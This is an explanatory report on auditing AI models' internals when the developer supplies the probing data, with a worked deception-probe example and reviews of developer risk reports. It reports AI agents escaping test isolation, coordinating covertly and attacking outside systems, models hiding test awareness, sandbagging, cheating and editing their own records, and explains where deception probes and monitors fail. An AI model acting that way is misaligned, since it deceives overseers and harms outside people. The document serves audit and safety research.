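# Auditing AI systems when the developer controls the data used to probe the model

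## What an auditor needs in order to look inside a model

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI model, or of the company that develops it, by someone outside that company. The auditor may be a government institute, a non-profit research group or a commercial firm. Auditors typically ask whether a model treats groups of people differently, helps with dangerous tasks or deceives its users. Regulators, customers and the developer may rely on the findings when they decide what to permit, buy or release.

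Most audits examine a model's behaviour by sending it prompts and studying the replies. Some also examine how the model produces those replies. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. Interpretability research tries to establish what those numbers represent. To do this, an auditor needs access to the model, example prompts, labels that state what each example is, reference inputs for comparison, and records of where the prompts, labels and reference inputs came from. The developer under audit often has this material already, and supplying it can save the auditor a great deal of work or keep users' private data in one place. It also gives the developer influence over the result, even if nobody interferes with the auditor's calculations.

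### Access to replies and access to internals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor write inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. That is enough for benchmark tests, hand-written attempts to provoke bad behaviour and automated searches that need only the model's replies. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), the activations, the gradients (measures of how much the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly) and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). This lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, apply interpretability methods and use fine-tuning to bring out capabilities that the model does not normally display. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as access to some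 activations but no weights. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which surveyed practice up to December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading models had only black-box access.

An auditor who sees only a model's replies can miss flaws. There are too many possible inputs to search, so auditors test only for the problems they think of. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's replies to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, compared two models from the developer Anthropic. When the testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified test settings 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the test unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.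 *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to show that a model may voice suspicion of a test less often without being less suspicious.

Averaging over more tests does not reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two hypothetical models. One shows the desired behaviour in every test and never in ordinary use, while the other shows it half the time in both. Both score one half on an even mixture of test-like and ordinary settings. An auditor who cannot look inside the model can try to detect the difference by scoring the two settings separately, but this requires a convincing imitation of ordinary use.

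Activations are another source of evidence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates them into readable text. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the translations contained signs that Claude was aware of being tested 16% of the time, although Claude never said so. Such signs appeared 26% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% of the time in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Anthropic warns that the translations can be wrong, and it took these measurements on its own models with its own tool.

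How much a model's internals help an auditor depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to do three audit tasks with varying amounts of access, data and compute. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, extra queries helped far more than extra access, because the outputs already contain the answer. For detecting lies by language models, access mattered more. On average, 100 transcripts with one layer of activations gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts alone. Researchers have had more trouble detecting when a model thinks it is being tested but doesn't say so. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a marker symbol whenever it took a prompt for a test, then checked whether methods that read the model's internals could recover that label. None of the methods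 they tried did so reliably.

### The main methods and the data each one needs

A model's weights exist whether or not anyone runs it, but it produces activations only when given an input. The activations an auditor can examine therefore depend on which inputs the model is given.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a reply is deceptive, from the model's activations. Fitting one requires labelled examples, such as activations from replies that someone has marked deceptive or honest. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

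Concept-based explanations describe how a model works in terms people already use. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph "bedroom" partly because it responds to beds. The method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) represents a concept as a direction in the model's activation space, and the user defines the concept by supplying examples. Concept-based explanations therefore require a collection of images or texts with concept labels.

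Feature attribution divides responsibility for one output among the parts of the input, such as the words of a prompt. A common version, integrated gradients, needs the input x and a baseline x₀, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. It scores each part of the input by adding up gradients along the straight path from x₀ to x. The scores sum to F(x) − F(x₀), the difference between the model's output on the two, so they explain the output only relative to the chosen baseline.

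Activation patching tests whether a model's internal activations affect its output. The auditor runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how much the output changes. This requires contrast pairs, which are matched prompts that ideally differ only in the property under study.

An auditor can use a steering vector to push a model towards a behaviour. To compute the vector, the auditor takes the model's average activation over prompts that bring out the behaviour and subtracts the average over prompts that bring out its opposite. The auditor then adds the vector, at a chosen strength, to the activations while the model runs. This method requires both sets of prompts and a control, such as an unrelated vector of the same size, to check whether any push of that size would have the same effect.

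A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild each of a model's activation vectors from a few entries in a learned dictionary of internal features. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the vector has dimensions, and the hope is that each entry matches one recognisable idea. Training takes a large body of text but no labels. A person then judges what an entry means from the inputs that activate it.

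### An example audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know how well a linear probe would detect a company's model deceiving its users. The first three steps below follow a method from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The counts and scores are invented for illustration.

1. Collect honest and deceptive examples. The auditor takes 200 short factual statements and presents each one twice as the model's own reply, once under an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once under an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. That gives 400 examples. The words of the reply are identical in each pair, so the label "deceptive" records the instruction and not a lie that the model chose to tell. *Data choice: the statements, the instructions and the meaning of the labels.* The instructions matter a great deal: across 2,000 probes, Natarajan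 and colleagues found that their wording accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

2. Record the activations. The model processes each example, and the auditor saves the activations from one layer, averaged over the reply. The average leaves out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words), so that the probe cannot simply pick up whether the statement turned out true. Each example is now a single list of numbers, x. *Data choice: which layer and which part of the reply to keep.*

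3. Fit the probe. A standard statistical procedure, logistic regression, finds a list of coefficients, w, of the same length as x. The score is w·x: multiply each activation by its coefficient and add up the results. If the lists had only two entries, with w = (0.8, −0.5) and x = (3, 1), the score would be 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.9. The procedure picks the coefficients that best separate the deceptive examples, which should score high, from the honest ones. *Data choice: which examples to fit on, and which to discard or hold back.*

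4. Set a threshold. The auditor runs the probe on 1,000 ordinary conversations, presumed honest, and finds that only ten of them score above 1.5. With the threshold there, the false-alarm rate is 1%, and the example that scored 1.9 counts as flagged. *Data choice: which conversations pass for ordinary, and on whose word they are honest.*

5. Run the probe on new inputs. The auditor takes 100 deceptive and 100 honest replies that played no part in the earlier steps. The probe flags 90 of the deceptive ones. *Data choice: the test replies and their labels.*

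6. Report. The catch rate is 90 ÷ 100, or 90%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Data choice: which results to publish, if the auditor ran several test sets.*

### Why a correct calculation can support a wrong conclusion

An auditor can carry out all six steps correctly and still mislead the reader. The 90% comes from one set of 100 replies, but most readers will take it to apply to the model's deceptions in general. That is right only if the 100 replies resemble those deceptions.

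Goyal and colleagues measured how large the gap can be. They trained probes on replies in which the model had been instructed to lie, and scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With the fullest access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds. In one of those other kinds, the model is put under pressure over possible harm and chooses a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. The probes for two of the models did no better than guessing on that kind.

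The activations may still contain the information when a probe fails this way. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe carried over from another setting scored only 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, while probes fitted directly to each of the study's three settings scored at least 0.869. The activations did separate deceptive from honest replies, but along a direction that the original training examples had not identified. Other methods can have similar problems. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a single neuron in an unchanged language model seemed to encode different concepts on different bodies of text. An auditor can therefore extend such findings to other inputs only as far as someone can show that those inputs resemble the ones the auditor tested.

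### Convenience, carelessness and steering

Suppose now that the developer supplied the 100 deceptive test replies in the example, and that every one of them is an instructed lie.

The developer may have sent only what was available. Labelled data are scarce, and Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that researchers have chosen datasets for such explanations almost entirely by which ones have concept labels. The shortage is worse for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because a model that lies in a fictional scenario may only be playing a part. Researchers use instructed lies instead because they are easy to produce and the instruction provides most of the label. Choosing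 them for convenience is not dishonest, and an independent auditor facing the same shortage might well have built the same dataset.

Careless selection differs because better data were available. An engineer might take the first 100 entries in a file without checking which kinds of deception they cover, or include the same statements in both the fitting data and the test data, which inflates the probe's score. Goyal and colleagues avoided this overlap by first dividing the statements between the two sets, a precaution that takes almost no effort.

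In deliberate steering, someone picks the examples to obtain a particular result. A developer can privately fit probes on its own copy of the model. If it learns that the probes catch instructed lies but miss concealment, it can send the auditor only examples of instructed lies. Checking the labels and the auditor's calculations would reveal no errors. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an audited party can manipulate the evidence. They also simulated a related trick, in which the developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's final yes-or-no predictions detected the substitution no better than chance.

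An auditor can examine the file of 100 replies and establish which kinds of deception are missing, but not whether the developer lacked examples, was rushed or left them out on purpose. To determine the reason, the auditor needs evidence from outside the file, such as what other examples the developer had and who made the selection. Whatever the reason, the catch rate is an equally poor guide to other kinds of deception, so the auditor can decline to generalise from it without accusing anyone of bad faith.

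## Listing every input to the audit and who supplied it

An auditor must know where a dataset came from to work out what is missing from it, so the first working step of an audit is to list every input and who created, selected and supplied it. These may be three different parties. In the example audit, the model wrote the 100 deceptive replies, an engineer at the developer may have picked them from a larger collection, and a colleague may have sent the file. The selection can change the result most, so the list should also describe the population, meaning the complete set of records from which the examples came.

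The table below lists the inputs that an audit of a model's internals usually needs. An auditor can copy it and replace the general entries with names, dates and file references. If nobody can say who chose an input, the entry should read "unknown".

| Input | Who can supply it | What the auditor can check | What the auditor must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer; the auditor, if the weights are public | Whether the replies match those of the released version | That the developer uses or sells this same version, with the same instructions and safeguards |
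| Prompts | The developer, the auditor or a public benchmark | Wording, repeats and the range of situations covered | That the developer did not train the model on them, or choose them after seeing the replies |
| Labels | Whoever wrote the examples, human annotators or another AI model | A random sample, which new annotators label without seeing the first labels | Facts that only the developer knows, such as the instructions the model had when it replied |
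| Probe training data | The developer, the auditor or earlier research | Overlap with the test data; whether a probe trained on other examples gives similar results | That the developer did not train probes privately and keep the examples that suited it |
| Baselines and control conditions | The developer, the auditor or earlier research | Whether the finding holds under other reasonable choices | That the developer did not try several and report one |
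| Thresholds | The developer or the auditor | Catch rates and false-alarm rates at other thresholds | That the conversations used to set the threshold were ordinary and honest |
| Logs and transcripts | The developer; the auditor, for tests it runs itself | Gaps, and whether separate sets of records agree | That the developer searched everywhere relevant, and that nobody altered or removed records |
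| Analysis tools | The developer, the auditor or another company | Accuracy on cases whose answers the auditor already knows | That the tool is as accurate on the evidence in the audit |
| Staff testimony | Current and former employees | Whether people who have not compared answers agree with each other and with the documents | That staff know the answer and feel free to give it |

An auditor's access determines how much of the third column it can complete. An auditor with the raw probe scores can try other thresholds in minutes, but one with only a summary has to accept the developer's threshold.

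METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI models, has described its work with developers in enough detail to fill in much of a list of audit inputs and who supplied them. It sometimes worked from a single company document, and at other times it tested unreleased models or examined records on a developer's premises.

### Reviewing a case that the developer has built

In several of these engagements, Anthropic assembled the evidence and the argument, and METR looked for weaknesses. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Anthropic had given them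 the full text of its report, a draft of an internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not passed one of its capability thresholds. The review does not explain how Anthropic chose the samples. METR's own data were mainly earlier estimates of the length of software tasks that Claude models could complete.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, based partly on an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the computation used in training after allowing for better algorithms. METR received the estimate and some details of the method but could not verify the figure directly. It judged that this estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only information relevant to its assessment that was withheld from the public.

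METR also considered running its own dataset of misbehaviour by AI models through Anthropic's monitors, the systems that detect suspicious activity by Claude. After talking to Anthropic's researchers, METR dropped the idea because the behaviours in its dataset did not closely match the ones the monitors were meant to detect. This was a sensible reason, but the decision meant that METR relied on Anthropic's own evidence about how accurate the monitors were.

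The review of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, drew on more outside evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a draft internal review, and responded to more than two dozen questions. METR added results from its own tests. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, though it had not used identical methods for the two models. It also considered that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR wrote that it would have been less confident that the risk was very low without that evidence.

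Anthropic's private answers made METR more confident on some points and less on others. Anthropic disclosed that its automated scan for training tasks that rewarded seeking power had failed on 4% of tasks. Its staff had given those tasks a basic check by hand, which reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

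An inventory should also record which draft of a document the auditor read. METR published separate reviews of the two versions of Anthropic's report it received on 11 February and 3 March 2026. It dropped two significant and six minor objections from the second review because Anthropic had revised the report. A reader with only the second review and no list of changes would not know that the first draft was weaker.

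Reviewers can rely on a developer's material without accepting the developer's conclusion. Anthropic gave METR further non-public material for a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude automating research and development posed very little catastrophic risk. METR found in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported that argument.

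*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) has the shortest list of inputs. It assesses Anthropic's argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers state that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers in this position can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence as Anthropic describes it and compare that description with what they already know, but they cannot check it against the underlying records. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes began work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. Two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's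 Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic provided extensive non-public data as well as a private version of the report.

### Checking what staff say

Some facts about a model are known only to the people who built it, so in the 2025 review METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability, and that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. As the last part of the check, METR planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the checklist.

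Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it replies. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked how large the pressure was, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later attributed the first answer to miscommunication inside Anthropic. An auditor can therefore receive a wrong answer from people who are trying to help, so asking for the records behind an answer is useful even when nobody suspects dishonesty.

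For many other claims, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. When METR published the review, it acknowledged that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

A developer can also influence testimony through the way it collects it. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic stated that none of 16 staff members thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. METR compared this with Anthropic's published description of the model and found that three of the 16 had originally thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Without a fuller account, METR could not tell whether the follow-up had cleared up a misunderstanding of the question or put pressure on them. For survey evidence, the inventory needs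 the original answers, the wording of any follow-up and the name of whoever conducted it.

### Transcripts found by the developer's searches

An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 gives an example of an inventory in which the main evidence is a very large set of records. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised message board. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who spent six days at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged before the visit that a full investigation of such an incident could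 take weeks or months.

| Input | What OpenAI supplied | What METR could check | What METR took on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that ran nearly all the others | GPT-5.6 Sol's replies to new prompts | OpenAI's description of the research model, and its statement that its own researchers could not use it either |
| Messages | 1.2 million entries, from which METR identified more than 70,000 messages and files | Signs of deletion or editing; with an OpenAI researcher, the entries left out | OpenAI's estimate that these entries held at least 95% of the agents' messages on the same system |
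| Transcripts | About 1,300, which OpenAI found by searching its records | Whether the transcripts accounted for a random sample of 100 messages | OpenAI's statement that it had redacted nothing in them |
| Times of events | Approximate start and end times for each run; exact times for 20 actions | METR's own estimates for those 20 actions | That its estimates were as good for other actions |
| Analysis tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of free use | A small share of the results, by hand | Much of what the tool reported about the transcripts |
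| Staff testimony | Conversations with nine researchers | Statements about records that METR also held | Statements about records that METR did not hold |

OpenAI found the roughly 285 transcripts in its first set by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This is a reasonable way to look for evidence of an attack, but it tends to miss agents that used the message board without taking part. Anyone who used that set to calculate the share of agents that joined the attack would probably get too high a figure.

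After METR pointed out gaps in its data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts. This time the search was only for the message board's location and the prefix that agents used to mark their messages. Another person with access to the records could repeat this search, and it did not depend on what the agents had used the board for. The team substantially expanded and revised its findings. For example, it had first thought one label in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but learned on its last visit that the label was an agent's name.

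To estimate how much was still missing, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many of their transcripts had gaps, however, so METR estimated that it held a bit over 90% of the activity. This method is good because the messages and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. But OpenAI supplied both, so comparing them could not reveal anything absent from both. Some agents had also altered small parts of their own records. METR found no large alterations but could not rule them out.

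The analysis tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, should have its own row because the model had also taken part in the incident. METR had too many long transcripts to read by hand in six days, so it used copies of the model to read them and select passages. One copy left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. An auditor in this position could run a sample of the transcripts through another company's model and compare the results, if the developer's confidentiality rules permit it.

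OpenAI had practical reasons for supplying the data this way. Its own investigation was still under way, and it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident. METR found the staff forthcoming and thought it valuable that OpenAI had brought in outsiders so early. But OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agents' earlier use of message boards in training and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems fell outside those dates. An inventory should list such limits beside the data, because they affect which records the auditor asks for.

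Developers can also overlook records in their own searches. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. If METR had relied on the original search, its dataset would have omitted one of the four known incidents, although Anthropic had not tried to hide it.

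An auditor that runs the tests itself avoids much of this uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute ran 43 tests of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of them, the model took actions outside the limits of the test that affected real people and organisations. Because the institute had run every test, it could calculate a rate of 21% for its test conditions without asking Anthropic how many other transcripts existed.

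### Recording who can withdraw, redact or veto

The terms of an engagement belong in the inventory too, because they affect which evidence reaches the reader. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in those months. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR could therefore combine its own tests with the companies' material. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

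The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. However, each could withdraw from the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. This option may have persuaded companies to join an untried process, but it also means that a reader cannot tell from the four names whether another company joined and then withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but says that it depends on good relations with companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

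Anthropic had more power over two of the reviews described above, because it could veto their publication, though it vetoed neither. METR reworded one minor point in the Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and Jurkovic and colleagues report no redactions in theirs. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the Opus 4.6 review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never appeared. That makes a veto less worrying than a silent exit, which outsiders would have no way to notice.

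A developer can also limit how much of the evidence an auditor may show. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, while METR's private report contained more than a hundred. In METR's later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The inventory can include a column in which the auditor marks each input as public, summarised or withheld.

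### Who chose the prompts behind interpretability findings

Interpretability evidence is harder to trace through these documents. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said its assessment, which drew partly on interpretability investigations, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model. METR's list of the non-public material it received includes no activations, probe datasets, steering vectors or comparison prompts. The review does not say who chose the prompts for the interpretability work or what Anthropic compared the results with, and it reports no attempt to rerun any of the work.

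METR nevertheless rated the information behind this claim as sufficient and agreed with it, and none of its objections to the claim concerned interpretability. Its agreement is easier to defend because the claim was only that Anthropic had looked and found nothing. Anthropic also made the stronger claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain", mainly because the model might have recognised the artificial test scenarios. To judge whether the interpretability work made up for that weakness, an auditor would need to know which prompts Anthropic had used and whether the model could have recognised those as tests too.

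The other engagements gave METR no obvious way to fill this gap. In its summary of the four-company assessment, METR mentions raw chains of thought but not activations or weights. At OpenAI, METR could not run the main model, so it could not have recorded that model's activations.

Outsiders need more than the published prompts to repeat an interpretability analysis. Anthropic translated Claude's activations into text to measure how often Claude was aware of being tested, including on a public coding benchmark. Outsiders can obtain the benchmark, but to repeat the measurement they also need Claude's activations on it, and to repeat the comparison with ordinary use they would need users' conversations as well. For each interpretability finding, the auditor should therefore record who chose the prompts, who chose the comparison, and whether anyone outside the company had both the data and the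 access to rerun the analysis. For the interpretability work on Opus 4.6, an auditor relying on METR's review would record the first two as not stated and note that no outside rerun was reported.

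## How the choice of examples and labels changes what a probe reports

The choice of examples and labels can distort a probe's results in four ways. The examples may omit situations in which the behaviour occurs, a surface feature of the text may correlate with the label, the examples may be too easy, or the labelling rule may exclude doubtful cases. All four can make the results look clear, but they require different checks.

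### Early evidence from images and text

Researchers found this problem in older models before they looked for it in deception probes. In 2022, Ramaswamy and colleagues used two public collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain an image classifier that recognises 365 kinds of scene, keeping the classifier and the explanation methods the same. The objects that best explained the answer "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with ADE20k, but a plaything and a road with Pascal. They also tested a method that names each neuron, a single unit of the network, after the objects that activate it strongly. The two collections led to very different names for 60 of 123 neurons. For example, neuron 239 was named a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

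Checking accuracy would not have revealed the disagreement. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed one direction in the classifier's activations from ADE20k and another from Pascal. The directions recognised their concepts well, with an average AUROC above 0.85. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The researchers suspected that differences in the datasets' contents were responsible. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and "dog" was in the Pascal explanation of corn fields but not in the ADE20k one.

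In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied an early language model by listing the ten sentences that most activated each neuron in each of several bodies of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about what songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people pulling objects out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four bodies of text. Annotators also found a pattern for 82% of randomly chosen directions, compared with 80% of neurons and 14% of random sets of sentences. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence of what a neuron or direction represents on other text.

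### Leaving out situations in which the behaviour occurs

Goyal and colleagues found that a probe trained on some kinds of deception often fails on others. Testing will not reveal this failure if the test set leaves out the same kinds of deception as the training set.

Much of the evidence concerns probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. One of their training sets pairs honest and deceptive instructions, as in the example audit, and another contains role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. Their test sets included role-play and a scenario in which an AI trading assistant can hide insider dealing from its manager. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in how the published code set the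 threshold. When they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in the role-play test.

The difference between kinds of lie was larger still. Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested probes of this type on two collections. In one, models gave false answers to trivia questions after being prompted in various ways. For the other, the researchers had trained 13 models to hide something, such as one that acted on a belief that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, was 0.85 on the prompted lies and 0.52 on the trained ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The choice of threshold may account for part of the fall, since AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, dropped less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Cooney and colleagues then prompted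 ordinary models to keep the same secret about the user's gender, and the probes still did little better than chance. For this secret, at least, the poor results were due to the kind of lie and not only to the effects of training.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar gap for sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. They asked a model science questions, first without context and then with a note in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer, and collected the cases in which the model switched. Probes for five kinds of truth, such as facts, logic and fiction, scored above 0.95 AUROC on their own kind but about 0.55 on these lies. A probe trained on every kind at once did well on all of them, so here too the activations contained information that the narrower probes missed. According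 to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe that is nearly perfect on its own kind of data can fall below chance on other kinds.

One average score can hide these differences. Natarajan and colleagues found that picking the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while picking the best probe for each kind, after seeing the results, raised it by 0.108.

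To expose a gap, the auditor can make a grid with the training situations down the side and the test situations across the top, and report a score in every cell instead of one average. The auditor should base the list of situations on the question the audit is meant to answer, because a list drawn from the supplied file will have the same gaps as the file. The auditor can then write or collect a few examples of each missing situation. Even ten are informative, because a probe that caught 90% of some kind of lie would miss five or more out of ten random examples only about once in 600 such tests.

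### Letting a surface cue accompany the label

Suppose every deceptive example in the developer's data has a particular phrase in its prompt, and no honest example does. A probe can then score well by detecting the phrase. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how this happens. Suppose the first responds to deception and the second only to the phrase. The honest examples average (0, 0), and the deceptive examples average (1, 3).

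A difference-in-means probe is a simple alternative to logistic regression. The auditor subtracts the honest average from the deceptive one:

w = (1, 3) − (0, 0) = (1, 3)

The midpoint between the two averages is (0.5, 1.5), so a threshold halfway between the groups is 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 5. A typical deceptive example from the developer scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, and a typical honest one scores 0. The probe separates them perfectly, but nine of the ten points come from the phrase. When the model deceives without the phrase, its activations are (1, 0) and the score is 1, which is below the threshold, so the probe misses the deception.

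Now suppose the auditor balances the data so that half the examples in each group contain the phrase. The honest average becomes (0, 1.5) and the deceptive average becomes (1, 1.5). Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives w = (1, 0), so the phrase no longer affects the score, and the midpoint threshold is 0.5.

| Example | Activations | Probe from the developer's data (threshold 5) | Probe from balanced data (threshold 0.5) |
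|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, with the phrase | (1, 3) | 10: caught | 1: caught |
| Deceptive, without the phrase | (1, 0) | 1: missed | 1: caught |
| Honest, with the phrase | (0, 3) | 9: false alarm | 0: passed |
| Honest, without the phrase | (0, 0) | 0: passed | 0: passed |

The developer's data cover only the first and last rows, where both probes are right. An auditor could test any number of examples of those two kinds without finding the problem.

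Something close to this has happened with probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. Their preferred probe scored 0.816 AUROC, and it classed between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four deception test sets as test-like. For comparison, prompt length alone scored 0.584, a count of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517. These checks ruled out some simple cues, but Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the probe tended to misclassify ordinary users' maths questions as tests when the questions resembled benchmark problems.

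*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied the format of prompts separately from their purpose. It used four groups of prompts: benchmark questions in their usual rigid format, conversational prompts from a test dataset, ordinary user requests, and ordinary requests that another AI model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured problems. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions against ordinary requests, classed 94.5% of the rewritten requests and none of the conversational test prompts as tests. A probe trained on all four groups was far more accurate on both, classing 7.2% of the rewritten requests and 100% of the conversational test prompts as tests. Rewriting ordinary requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the cue was the rigid format rather than formal language.

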